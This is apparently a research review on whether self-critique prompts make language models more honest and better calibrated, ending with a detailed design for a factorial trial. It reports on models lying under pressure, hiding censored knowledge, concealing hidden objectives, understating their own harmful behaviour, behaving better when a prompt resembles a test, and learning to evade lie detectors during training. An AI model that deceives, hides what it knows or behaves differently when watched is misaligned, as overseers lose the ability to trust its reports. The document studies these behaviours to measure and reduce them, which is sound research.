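Honesty is separate from calibration. Researchers use "honesty" for at least three kinds of behaviour: admitting limits in knowledge or ability, claiming no more than the evidence supports, and reporting truthfully on one's own conduct. A self-critique prompt could improve any one of these without affecting the others.

### Checking honesty without taking the model's word for it

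To test whether a model's answers disclose its limits, researchers ask for something it can't provide, such as live information or a description of a smell. They already know the limit exists, so a judge only has to check whether the answer acknowledges it. To test for overstatement, they control the evidence. They might describe a correlation with an obvious alternative explanation and see whether the answer presents it as proof of cause and effect.

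Conduct is harder to check, because researchers need to know what the model did or believed. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares a model's answer under pressure to lie with its answer to a neutral question. A false answer given only under pressure is a lie, while one given both times is probably a mistake. Larger models were more accurate on this test but no more honest. The test relies on the model answering the neutral question truthfully, so it would miss a model that lied both times.

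Researchers can also train a model to lie, so that they know which of its statements are false. But *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) shows that many such models don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. If training has changed what the model treats as true, its false statement is an error rather than a lie, and a prompt that doesn't produce a confession hasn't necessarily failed. Cooney and colleagues built 13 reasoning models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the models' written reasoning.

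### Adding a critique to a prompt about limits

*Self-Critique-Guided Curiosity Refinement* (Ho and Fan, 2025) tested a critique step on HoneSet, a set of 930 queries for checking whether a model admits its limits. Some ask for current information, some rest on a false premise, and others require senses or file formats the model lacks.

Ho and Fan extended an existing three-step method called curiosity-driven prompting, in which the model answers the query, lists points of confusion and the outside resources it would need, and then revises its answer. They added a critique and a second revision. In the critique, the model rates its answer from 1 to 10 on how well it acknowledges limits, how useful its guidance is, and how appropriately it handles the solution. It must justify each rating before giving it.

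GPT-4o labelled the answers of ten models from OpenAI, Google and Meta as honest or dishonest, and separately scored them out of 10 for honesty and helpfulness combined. The table averages the published results over the ten models.

| Prompt | Answers judged honest | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | 55.6% | 6.68 |
| Curiosity-driven prompting | 76.0% | 7.69 |
| The same, plus critique and revision | not reported | 7.89 |

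The critique raised every model's combined score, but only by 0.2 points on average, compared with 1.0 for the shorter method. The relative gain over the shorter method ranged from 1.4% for GPT-4o to 4.3% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4o had little room to improve, since it already scored 8.63, but Llama 3 8B had more room and still only went from 6.94 to 7.14.

It is also unclear whether the critique made the answers more honest. Ho and Fan report the share of honest answers only for the shorter method, and the combined score could have risen because the guidance became more useful. The critique's three criteria also closely match the ones GPT-4o used to score the answers, and the revision prompt gave its main goal as "enhancing its score according to evaluation standards", so the model was in effect revising to meet the criteria it would be scored on. The longer method also used two more calls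 to the model, and the experiment did not test whether using those calls for "please reconsider" would have worked as well.

The shorter method provides stronger evidence for a named step. When the model listed what it didn't know and then answered again, the share of honest answers rose by about 20 percentage points. But this comparison, too, was with a single answer, so a second draft without the list might have produced some of the gain. Nearly all the queries also call for an admission of some kind, so a model that disclaimed every ability would do well on the honesty label. Without ordinary questions in the set, the label can't show whether the model got better at judging when a disclaimer is needed.

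### Restoring caution about cause and effect

The largest effect of a short critique prompt on recent models comes from *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026). The study used six scenarios about companies adopting generative AI. In one, staff wrote reports 40% faster after their company adopted AI, but the company had changed its workflow at the same time. None of the scenarios contained enough evidence to show that AI had caused the improvement.

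Okumura presented each scenario in two versions, one with an academic request to examine the data logically "from the perspective of causal relationships" and one with a practical request for management advice in a form the user could present at a meeting. Claude Opus 4.7 scored each response from 0 to 3. To score at least 2, which counted as cautious, a response had to name a specific alternative explanation, such as reverse causation or a confounder (another factor that could account for the correlation).

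In a second experiment, the models gave new answers to the practical requests and then received one more instruction in the same conversation: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The table gives the share of cautious responses among the 60 from each model in each column.

| Model | Academic request | Practical request | After reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|
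| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 18.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0% | 16.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100.0% | 13.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

(The practical figures come from the second experiment. The first gave similar ones, between 6.7% and 18.3%.)

The models could identify the weaknesses in the evidence, but usually didn't mention them when a user wanted advice. The instruction that restored their caution both asked them to reconsider and told them to look at causation. Okumura tested no other wording, and lists a plain "please think about it again" among the alternatives for later work. The result therefore can't show whether the models needed the reference to causation or would have become cautious after any request to reconsider.

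The academic request contained the same phrase about causal relationships and produced caution at least 91.7% of the time without the model reviewing its answer. Mentioning causation may therefore be enough, although the academic request also put no pressure on the model to recommend anything. Liu and colleagues found something similar in their translation experiment, where telling a model to consider safety accounted for most of the effect and having it review its own output added little.

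The shared phrase also complicates Okumura's explanation that practical settings suppress caution by making models try to be helpful. One request told the models to think about causation and the other didn't, so the setting was not the only difference. The wording of the practical requests may have mattered too. In five scenarios the user wanted a recommendation or help in justifying one, and only 1 of 200 responses in the first experiment was cautious. In the sixth the user asked "How should we judge this?", and 34 of 40 responses were cautious. Okumura noticed this pattern only afterwards, and because only one scenario asked that kind of question, something else about it could explain the difference.

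The scoring also favours the instruction. A model that has been told to consider causal relationships is likely to mention confounders, and an answer that mentions one counts as cautious even if it still recommends the same action. Every scenario had weak evidence, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction would also make a model doubt the results of a good randomised trial. As with HoneSet, the models may have become more likely to express doubt without getting better at judging when doubt is justified.

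Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own responses, which is a smaller concern. Okumura scored 50 of them without seeing Opus's scores and agreed with 90% of those scores, though all 50 were answers to practical requests. The large differences in the table probably don't depend on the judge, but they come from six scenarios repeated ten times each, all on one subject and in Japanese.

### Honesty prompts on models that hide what they know

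*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies open models whose Chinese developers trained them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often make false statements about these topics but occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge. Studying these models avoids the problem that Cooney and colleagues raised about models artificially trained to lie.

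Casademunt and colleagues tuned their prompts on ten questions, then tested them on 90 others. The test included more than 1,500 facts, which came from an uncensored model's answers and were checked by another model. The best prompts for Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking contained no steps to work through. The first was three short sentences, ending with "Honesty is your highest priority." The second told the model to act as "a neutral encyclopedia" and provide complete and accurate information.

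Several other methods worked better than these instructions. One was to fill the prompt with 16 earlier questions that the model had answered truthfully. Honesty also rose notably in a control, similar to a placebo, that used random conversations unrelated to truthfulness. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit may come from simply having other conversations in the prompt, which seems to weaken the model's habit of censoring.

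Letting the models reason before answering did not significantly change their honesty. This suggests that more thinking is not enough, at least for models trained to hide something. A scaffold that only makes such a model write more would probably not help either.

### Asking a model whether it told the truth

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the censored models could recognise their own false answers. In the confession version, the model answered a question and was then asked, "Did you make any factually inaccurate or biased statements in your last response?" In the other version, the model judged the same answer as if a different model had written it.

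When answers were presented as another model's, the censored models classified them almost as accurately as GPT-4.1 mini, which was not censored. Asking for a confession worked on Qwen3-32B but produced more false alarms. It failed on the smaller model, which confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

Attributing the answer to another model therefore helped more than asking the model to own up. Dhuliawala and colleagues had found a related benefit from hiding the draft while a model checked its facts. A scaffold that ends with "was your answer honest?" uses the less effective framing, and adding more questions about "your answer" wouldn't fix that. The finding is evidence that the form of a step can matter, although the change that helped here takes only one sentence.

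Researchers at Anthropic reached similar conclusions about simple methods in *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*. They used five settings in which models made statements they believed to be false. When asked separately to classify the statements, the models distinguished lies from truthful ones with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect lies. On lies unlike those in training, the trained detectors barely beat models that were only prompted, and larger prompted models often beat them.

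None of the reported results from these experiments compares an elaborate honesty prompt with a one-sentence request of the same kind, so they provide no evidence that the elaborate prompt works better and don't show that the two are equally good.

### Training models to confess

Training has had larger effects on honesty than most prompts have, as it did on calibration. In the same five settings, training on general examples of honest behaviour raised the models' honesty from 27% to 65%. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained a model on only 770 examples of admitting to factual errors, and the model also became willing to admit to hidden objectives that the researchers had given it in its instructions. Over several rounds of questioning, its answers revealed almost perfectly whether it had a hidden objective and what the objective was.

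*Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, by Chaurasia, Tan and Li, describes simple training conversations. The model answers a factual question, lying half the time, and is then asked whether it lied. It either confesses or confirms that it told the truth. The follow-up is a plain question with no list of steps, so the method works without a scaffold. However, the trained model makes more factual mistakes on questions similar to those in its training, perhaps partly because it practised the lies along with the confessions.

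Even a model willing to be honest may be unable to describe its behaviour accurately. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) described situations to models and asked how they would behave. Their predictions correlated at only 0.04 with their actual behaviour, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The models also understated how often they behaved harmfully. Asking about AI assistants in general removed most of the understatement and raised the correlation to 0.16. Having models compare two situations raised it to 0.22.

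That test required a prediction, whereas a critique prompt concerns an answer that the model can reread. Rereading should make the task easier, but only for behavior that shows in the text. For example, a model can check whether its answer cites a source, but it may have no reliable way to tell whether it would have reached a different conclusion if the user had not stated an opinion.

### Filling in the checklist

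One objection to honesty scaffolds is that a model can complete every line without being honest. Most of the checklists Fan Huang examined in *ReFlect* were formulaic, and a judge that rewards headings, like the one in İşcan's experiment, would still give them credit.

More admissions of fault don't show that a model has become more honest, because models can also confess too readily. In *Did you lie?*, researchers questioned three ordinary models about four traits they hadn't been trained to have, such as inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B confessed in 31 of 160 cases, compared with 1 and 4 for two Qwen models. Some of these confessions may be accurate, since ordinary models do sometimes invent citations. Still, a scaffold that doubled the confessions from a model like Llama might only have made the model more agreeable. Researchers need to count false confessions,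 just as they need to count right answers that a critique makes wrong.

Checklist entries are easier to verify than a general assurance of honesty. If an agent writes that it ran all the tests, someone can compare the entry with the log and see whether it is false. This advantage over "please reconsider" helps people oversee the model but doesn't make it more honest, and it depends on someone reading the log.

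The advantage could also disappear if developers trained models to produce checklists that pass inspection. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) studied a related case, in which developers train a model against a lie detector. The model could become more honest or learn to evade the detector. It was more likely to become honest when the detector caught a high share of lies and the training kept the model close to its original behaviour. If the same holds for checklists, one that catches few lies would be a poor basis for training. Using it only as a prompt carries less risk, because the model isn't trained on which entries pass.

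### When the prompt looks like a test

Another objection is that a numbered "honesty audit" looks more like a safety test than "please reconsider" does. If a model has learned to behave especially well in tests, it may answer the audit more honestly for that reason, and an experimenter would wrongly credit the steps.

Okumura's results make this plausible. The models were far more cautious when the request resembled an exam question than when it resembled ordinary work, and Okumura warns that benchmarks written like exam questions may overstate how careful models are in practice. But Okumura did not examine whether the models took either request for a test. The exam-like request also included an explicit instruction to consider causation, which is a simpler explanation for their caution.

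Other results from the same study suggest that models can be careful without an exam. The question "How should we judge this?", which a manager might ask, produced caution in 34 of 40 responses. The instruction to reconsider also came in the middle of a conversation about business advice. But it was rather formal, so it may still have led the model to treat the conversation as a different kind.

If the audit's formal wording makes a model more honest in everyday use, it is useful to users even if the individual steps do nothing. The reason it works matters more to someone who wants to know how the model behaves when nobody is auditing it, because an audit that works by resembling a test doesn't show this.

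Test recognition can also hide a real difference between prompts. If the task looks like a test, the model may answer as honestly as it can before any critique begins, and the scaffold and the plain request will then score the same. A fair comparison therefore needs tasks that look like ordinary work. It also needs to vary the tone separately from the steps, with a casual version of the scaffold and a formal version of "please reconsider".

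## How to run a trial that would settle the question

None of the studies so far has compared a structured scaffold with a plain request to reconsider, a placebo prompt and fresh attempts in a single experiment on honesty and calibration. The trial described here does so for a scaffold with four steps:

1. State the assumptions your answer depends on.
2. Look for evidence against your answer.
3. Find the weakest step in your reasoning.
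4. Rate your confidence from 0 to 100.

Each step has a heading and two or three sentences of instructions. After the last step, the prompt includes an instruction to keep or revise the answer.

The model first answers every question once, and the experimenters save these drafts. They then apply every review prompt to the same drafts, so no prompt gets an easier set of answers to check. The questions should be hard enough that about 60% of the drafts are right, which leaves plenty of right answers to keep and wrong ones to repair. The experimenters should choose the questions in an earlier pilot run. If they chose questions because the saved drafts were wrong, a fresh attempt would tend to do better simply because some of those drafts were wrong by chance.

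The model has no search engine or other outside source during the review, so any gain must come from the review itself or from the extra attempt at the question.

### The conditions

| Condition | What follows the draft | Main comparison | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second pass | Nothing | n/a | Baseline |
| Question repeated | The original question | No second pass | A second attempt |
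| Generic instruction | "Please reconsider your answer, then keep it or revise it" | Question repeated | Being asked to review |
| Placebo | Four filler tasks, as long as the scaffold | Generic instruction | Length, layout and extra writing |
| Headings only | The four headings without instructions | Full scaffold | The detail under the headings |
| Steps shuffled | The four steps in a random order | Full scaffold | The order of the steps |
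| Full scaffold | All four steps | Placebo | The content of the steps |
| Full scaffold minus one step (four versions) | Three steps and one filler task | Full scaffold | That step, when the other three are present |
| Equal-budget resampling | Several fresh attempts and a vote | Full scaffold | Critique against the same amount of computation |

The placebo is the hardest condition to write. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (Watkins and Newbold, 2020) describes the same difficulty in therapy trials, where a placebo that matches a treatment in rationale and credibility tends to become a real treatment. A filler task such as "restate the question" might lead a model to notice that it had misread it. Safer fillers would be listing the proper nouns in the answer or naming its subject area. The fillers should also produce about as much text as the real steps,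 which the experimenters can check in the pilot.

Filler can also lower accuracy. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026), a paper on experimental design, cites evidence that irrelevant additions to a prompt have this effect on arithmetic. If the placebo does worse than the generic instruction, the filler may be distracting the model, in which case comparing the scaffold with the placebo will overstate the scaffold's benefit.

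For resampling, the experimenters count the tokens the model reads and writes while using the full scaffold, then let the model make as many fresh attempts as fit within that number. The draft counts as one vote alongside the fresh attempts. The share of fresh attempts that agree with the draft also serves as its confidence rating.

In his study of prompts and training for small programming models, İşcan used a decision rule that would suit this trial. A prompt had to beat first the untreated baseline and then its own placebo. If it beat only the baseline, he attributed the gain to the prompt's form. In this trial, the scaffold should also have to beat resampling before anyone credits the gain to critique.

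### Sixteen combinations of four steps

Removing one step at a time doesn't show what each step does alone. Watkins and Newbold make this point about Jacobson's trial of cognitive therapy. The therapy's three components could have formed eight combinations, including one with no components, and the trial tested three.

The four steps can be combined in 2⁴ = 16 ways, each tested with its own prompt. In each prompt, each of the four positions contains either the real step or a filler task of the same length. The prompt with four fillers is the placebo, and the prompt with four real steps is the full scaffold. Four more are the versions with one step removed. With the six other conditions in the table, the trial has 22 conditions.

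The main effect of a step is the average result of the eight prompts that include it minus the average result of the eight that don't. *Optimization of smartphone psychotherapy for depression and anxiety among patients with cancer*, the protocol for a therapy trial, estimates the effects of its components in this way. Every question goes through all 16 prompts, and all the results help to estimate the effect of each step. Comparing the full scaffold with a version that lacks one step would use the results from only two prompts.

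The design also shows whether steps duplicate or reinforce each other. Suppose that listing assumptions and looking for counter-evidence both tend to expose the same errors. Averaged over the other two steps, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Without the counter-evidence step | With the counter-evidence step |
|---|---|---|
| Without the assumptions step | 60% | 64% |
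| With the assumptions step | 64% | 64% |

Removing either step from a prompt that has both changes nothing, so a dismantling trial would make both look useless. The factorial design gives each step a main effect of 2 points, the average of a 4-point gain without the other step and no gain with it. The interaction is the difference between those two gains, (64 − 64) − (64 − 60) = −4 points, and the minus sign indicates that the steps are redundant. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as much data as detecting a main effect of the same size.

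Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) have already run a design of this kind on prompts, in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*. They combined eight options for an instruction with ten worked examples, each present or absent, and gave two models all 8,192 resulting prompts. Adding up the effects of the individual components explained 72% of the variation in one model's performance and 77% in the other's. The score was a probability read directly from the model, with no random sampling, so most of the remaining variation probably came from interactions between components. But every prompt ended in the same question, "3+2=", so the results may not apply to other questions.

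Xie and colleagues study designs in which every prompt has the same number of components. The six prompts with exactly two real steps form a small design of this type, with each step appearing three times and each pair of steps once. This design can show which steps work better than others, but not whether any step works at all, because adding one step always means leaving out another. The trial could also vary length separately, as *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) did by testing long and short versions of its prompts. Fillers make this unnecessary unless the pilot shows that they distract the model.

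### Measuring calibration and honesty

After the review, the experimenters ask the model how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that its original draft was right. They ask this in every condition except resampling, where they use the share of agreeing attempts instead. This gives them ratings to compare even when the scaffold's confidence step is missing. Comparing the scaffold with and without that step then tests whether rating confidence during the review helps, beyond giving a rating at the end.

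The Brier score is the main measure of calibration, and AUROC is the measure of discrimination. Both should use the model's ratings without rescaling. Since the drafts are the same in every condition, a lower Brier score has to come from better ratings. A second rating, for the final answer, would show the confidence a user would see.

To test honesty, the trial should use tasks that look like ordinary work and have answers a program can check. For example, the model might receive eight files and a request for a short report, with a line listing the files it read in full. The program cuts some of the files short and logs which ones. The model can see the cuts in its own conversation, so it can report them accurately. A report counts as honest if its list matches the log. Listing a truncated file is an error, and so is leaving out a complete one. A model therefore can't score well by saying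 that every file was cut short.

The drafts already contain this line, so the experimenters can also calculate a keep rate and a repair rate for honesty. They can add paired tasks for other kinds of honesty. For example, a company's results might come from a sound randomised trial in one version of a task and from a confounded comparison in the other. A model that expresses the same doubt about both gets one of them wrong.

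None of these main outcomes requires a judge. If a model has to grade free text, it should see only the final answer, without the headings or the written review, and shouldn't be told which prompt produced it. An easy way to test such a judge is to have it grade İşcan's dummy response, which had the right vocabulary but no content.

Programs that extract answers from a model's text can also introduce errors. When Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for finding the final answer in one model's output, measured accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A scaffold changes the layout of a response, which can affect extraction, so the experimenters should collect the final answer in a separate message with a fixed format.

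### How many questions

When two prompts review the same drafts, most questions don't help to separate them, because both prompts lead to a right answer or both lead to a wrong one. What matters is the share of questions on which exactly one of them is right, called the disagreement rate, d. If one prompt is right on b of the questions and wrong on the other prompt's, and the reverse happens on c, then

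d = b + c, and the difference in accuracy is δ = b − c.

The number of questions needed is

N = (1.960 × √d + 0.842 × √(d − δ²))² / δ².

The value 1.960 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.842 to 80% power. To detect 3 points when the prompts disagree on 10% of questions:

- √0.10 = 0.3162, and 1.960 × 0.3162 = 0.6198
- √(0.10 − 0.0009) = 0.3148, and 0.842 × 0.3148 = 0.2651
- (0.6198 + 0.2651)² = 0.7830
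- 0.7830 / 0.0009 = 870

With 870 questions, the model would typically answer about 57 correctly only with the better prompt and about 30 correctly only with the other. The comparison depends only on those 87 questions.

The conflict forecasts give a more cautious disagreement rate of 13.9%, since free reflection and the five questions differed in 43 of 310 cases. With this rate, the same calculation gives (0.7307 + 0.3129)² / 0.0009, or about 1,210 questions. With 310 cases, Nemkova and Indukuri had 80% power to detect a difference in accuracy of about 6 points. Each of their forecasts was a majority vote over three runs, which removes some random variation, so single reviews might disagree more often.

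The disagreement rate varies from one pair of prompts to another. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that the smallest detectable difference therefore depends on the comparison as well as the number of questions. In İşcan's study of the Popper-inspired skill, the full version and the headings disagreed on 24 of 164 problems with the small model but on 4 of 163 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The spread is similar for compressed copies of models. In 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected, the middle half of the disagreement rates ran from 6.4% to 22.5%. At 22.5%, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,960 questions.

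A pilot is the best source for the disagreement rate. Without one, the experimenters can assume the largest possible rate, which is the sum of the two error rates. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* used that assumption to plan a comparison of two medical tests. It protects against choosing too small a sample, but can make the sample larger than necessary.

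General-purpose power calculators can lead to a trial with too few questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example with accuracies of 65% and 60%. The correct number of questions was 1,028, but a natural way of adapting the output of three common calculators to paired data gave 515. Kotawala's formula is a slightly simpler version of the one above and gives almost the same results.

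The experimenters should also choose in advance which form of the statistical test to use. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, the p-value was 0.049 with the standard form of McNemar's test and 0.054 with the exact form. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact conditional form has considerably less power than the standard form or a variant called mid-p.

Calibration needs a separate sample-size calculation, because the difference between two Brier scores on a question isn't limited to −1, 0 and 1. The number of questions needed becomes N = (1.960 + 0.842)² × s² / δ², where δ is the difference to be detected and s is the standard deviation of the per-question differences, which has to be estimated from the pilot. If s were 0.15, detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 1,770 questions.

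A reasonable size would be 2,000 questions for each of the two main outcomes. Detecting a 3-point difference in honesty at a disagreement rate of 13.9% requires about 1,720 questions after correcting for separate tests of all four steps. With 22 conditions and four models, the trial has 352,000 combinations of question, condition and model. That is feasible, since Huang and Zhang's study of sycophancy used more than twice as many replayed conversations.

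2,000 questions built from 20 templates contain much less information than 2,000 unrelated ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the margin of error on one reading test. The honesty tasks are most at risk of having too many related questions, because realistic files are slow to write and tempting to reuse. Running the same question several times helps less than adding questions. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, but no number of repeats could have brought it below about 6.6.

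### Showing that two prompts are the same

The second answer, that any reflection works equally well, predicts no difference between the full scaffold and the generic instruction. A non-significant result can't confirm this, because a small enough study will find no significant difference between almost any two prompts.

Equivalence testing reverses the usual burden of proof by making an important difference the null hypothesis. Before collecting data, the experimenters declare a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests to rule out that the scaffold is better, or worse, by more than the margin. In practice, they check whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

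If the true difference is zero, 80% power requires

N = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d / margin².

The second number is 1.282 instead of 0.842 because both tests have to succeed, so each can fail only 10% of the time. A 3-point margin requires about 950 questions at 10% disagreement and about 1,320 at 13.9%. Singh's tables use 0.842, which gives about 60% power, so their sample sizes should be almost 40% larger. If the scaffold is really 1 point better than the generic instruction, showing the difference is below 3 points requires about 2,150 questions at 13.9% disagreement.

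Researchers rarely state an equivalence margin in advance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated one. Stating it in advance matters partly because a wide margin makes equivalence easy to show. For example, İşcan declared all four versions of the prompt equivalent within 5 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had less than 5 points left to gain.

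*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. For a critique prompt, the best guide is the total benefit of reflection. If the generic instruction improves honesty by 10 points over no second pass, a 3-point margin is sensible. If it improves honesty by only 2 points, a scaffold could lose the entire benefit and still count as equivalent under that margin. A 1-point margin would be more appropriate, but it needs nine times as many questions, or about 11,900 at 13.9% disagreement. The trial is therefore much more informative on tasks where reflection has a large effect.

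In addition to the test at the declared margin, the trial should report the smallest margin its data support, so that readers can decide whether a difference of that size matters to them. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, reported this figure instead of choosing a margin. In a trial with 2,000 questions, 13.9% disagreement and an observed difference of 0.5 points, it would be about 1.9 points.

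The difference between two prompts can also be statistically significant but small enough that the prompts count as equivalent. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four of 12 models did significantly better in one language, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the equivalence margin of 10. A very large trial will probably find some differences like this, which are real but too small to justify a longer prompt.

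### Wordings and models

A trial that uses only one wording of each prompt can't separate the effect of the prompt's structure from the effect of its wording. İşcan cites earlier research in which changing only the spacing, separators and capital letters in a prompt moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. The trial should use at least five wordings of every prompt, some casual and some formal, and assign them to questions at random. Every condition should have the same range of tone, so that the scaffold isn't the only prompt that looks like a safety test.

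The main result for each comparison should be the average over wordings, along with its spread. If the scaffold beats the generic instruction in two wordings and loses in three, the average describes very little. People who expect the generic instruction to do well should write and test its wordings, and they should have as much time as the scaffold's supporters have for theirs.

The models should include a current model that always reasons before answering, one with its reasoning turned off, and at least two smaller models. Each needs its own set of questions, hard enough to leave room for improvement. Changes in accuracy are easier to compare across models as odds than as percentage points. An increase from 50% to 52% multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.08, while an increase from 95% to 97% multiplies them by 1.7. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) used a scale of this kind to compare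 the effects of three prompts on two document collections, because accuracy was about 20 points higher on one than on the other. The experimenters should report each model separately, since an average could hide the fact that a scaffold helps small models but not the strongest one.

### Did the model carry out the step?

If removing the counter-evidence step changes nothing, the model may never have looked for counter-evidence. Completed headings don't show that it did, because most of the checklists in *ReFlect* were formulaic. In Nemkova and Indukuri's study, 76.5% of the diagnoses were "model ambiguity", a label that a model could also produce by default, though they cite the mix of diagnoses as evidence that their model engaged with the list of labels.

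A better check is to plant known errors in additional drafts. One draft might depend on a false assumption, another conflict with a fact the model knows, and a third contain one bad step in an otherwise sound argument. If the steps work as intended, listing assumptions should expose the first error most often, and looking for counter-evidence should expose the second most often. Human readers who don't know which prompt the model received can judge whether the review identified the error. Planted errors may be easier to fix than a model's own, as Tsui found, so these drafts should supplement the main set.

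The readers should also examine reviews the model writes without the scaffold. If the model already looks for counter-evidence in 80% of its replies to "please reconsider", adding that step to the prompt can make little difference.

The main analysis has to include every response, even those in which the model skipped a step of the critique. Models may complete the steps more often on easy questions, so leaving out incomplete critiques could make the structured prompt look better than it is.

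### Reading the results

The readings in the table apply separately to each outcome and model. "Better" means significantly better, and "equivalent" means within the declared margin.

| Result | The named steps matter | Any reflection does as well | The gain comes from extra attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full scaffold is better than the placebo, the generic instruction and resampling, and some steps have clear main effects | Supported | Contradicted | Contradicted |
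| The full scaffold, placebo and generic instruction are equivalent, and all are better than the repeated question and resampling | Contradicted | Supported | Contradicted |
| Resampling is equivalent to or better than every review prompt, and better than no second pass | Not supported, since the steps add nothing to the same computation | Not supported, for the same reason | Supported |
| The generic instruction and the repeated question are equivalent, and both are better than no second pass | Depends on whether the scaffold does better still | Contradicted, because being asked to reflect adds nothing | Supported |
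| The headings and the full scaffold are equivalent, and both are better than the placebo | Supported in a weaker form, in which naming a step is enough | Contradicted | Contradicted if both are also better than resampling |
| Removing any one step makes no difference, but single steps are better than the placebo | Supported, with redundant steps | Contradicted, although a dismantling trial alone would seem to support it | Contradicted if the single steps are also better than resampling |
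| Each step mainly exposes the kind of planted error it targets | Supported for planted errors | Contradicted for planted errors | Contradicted for planted errors |
| The scaffold repairs more answers and loses more right ones, with d′ unchanged | Not supported, because only willingness to change has risen | Undecided | Undecided |
| The scaffold lowers stated confidence and the Brier score, with AUROC unchanged | Supported only for average confidence, if the placebo doesn't do the same | Supported only for average confidence, if the generic instruction has an equivalent effect | Undecided |
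| No condition is better than no second pass, and all are equivalent to it | No gain to explain | No gain to explain | No gain to explain |
| No significant differences, but the intervals extend beyond the margin | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
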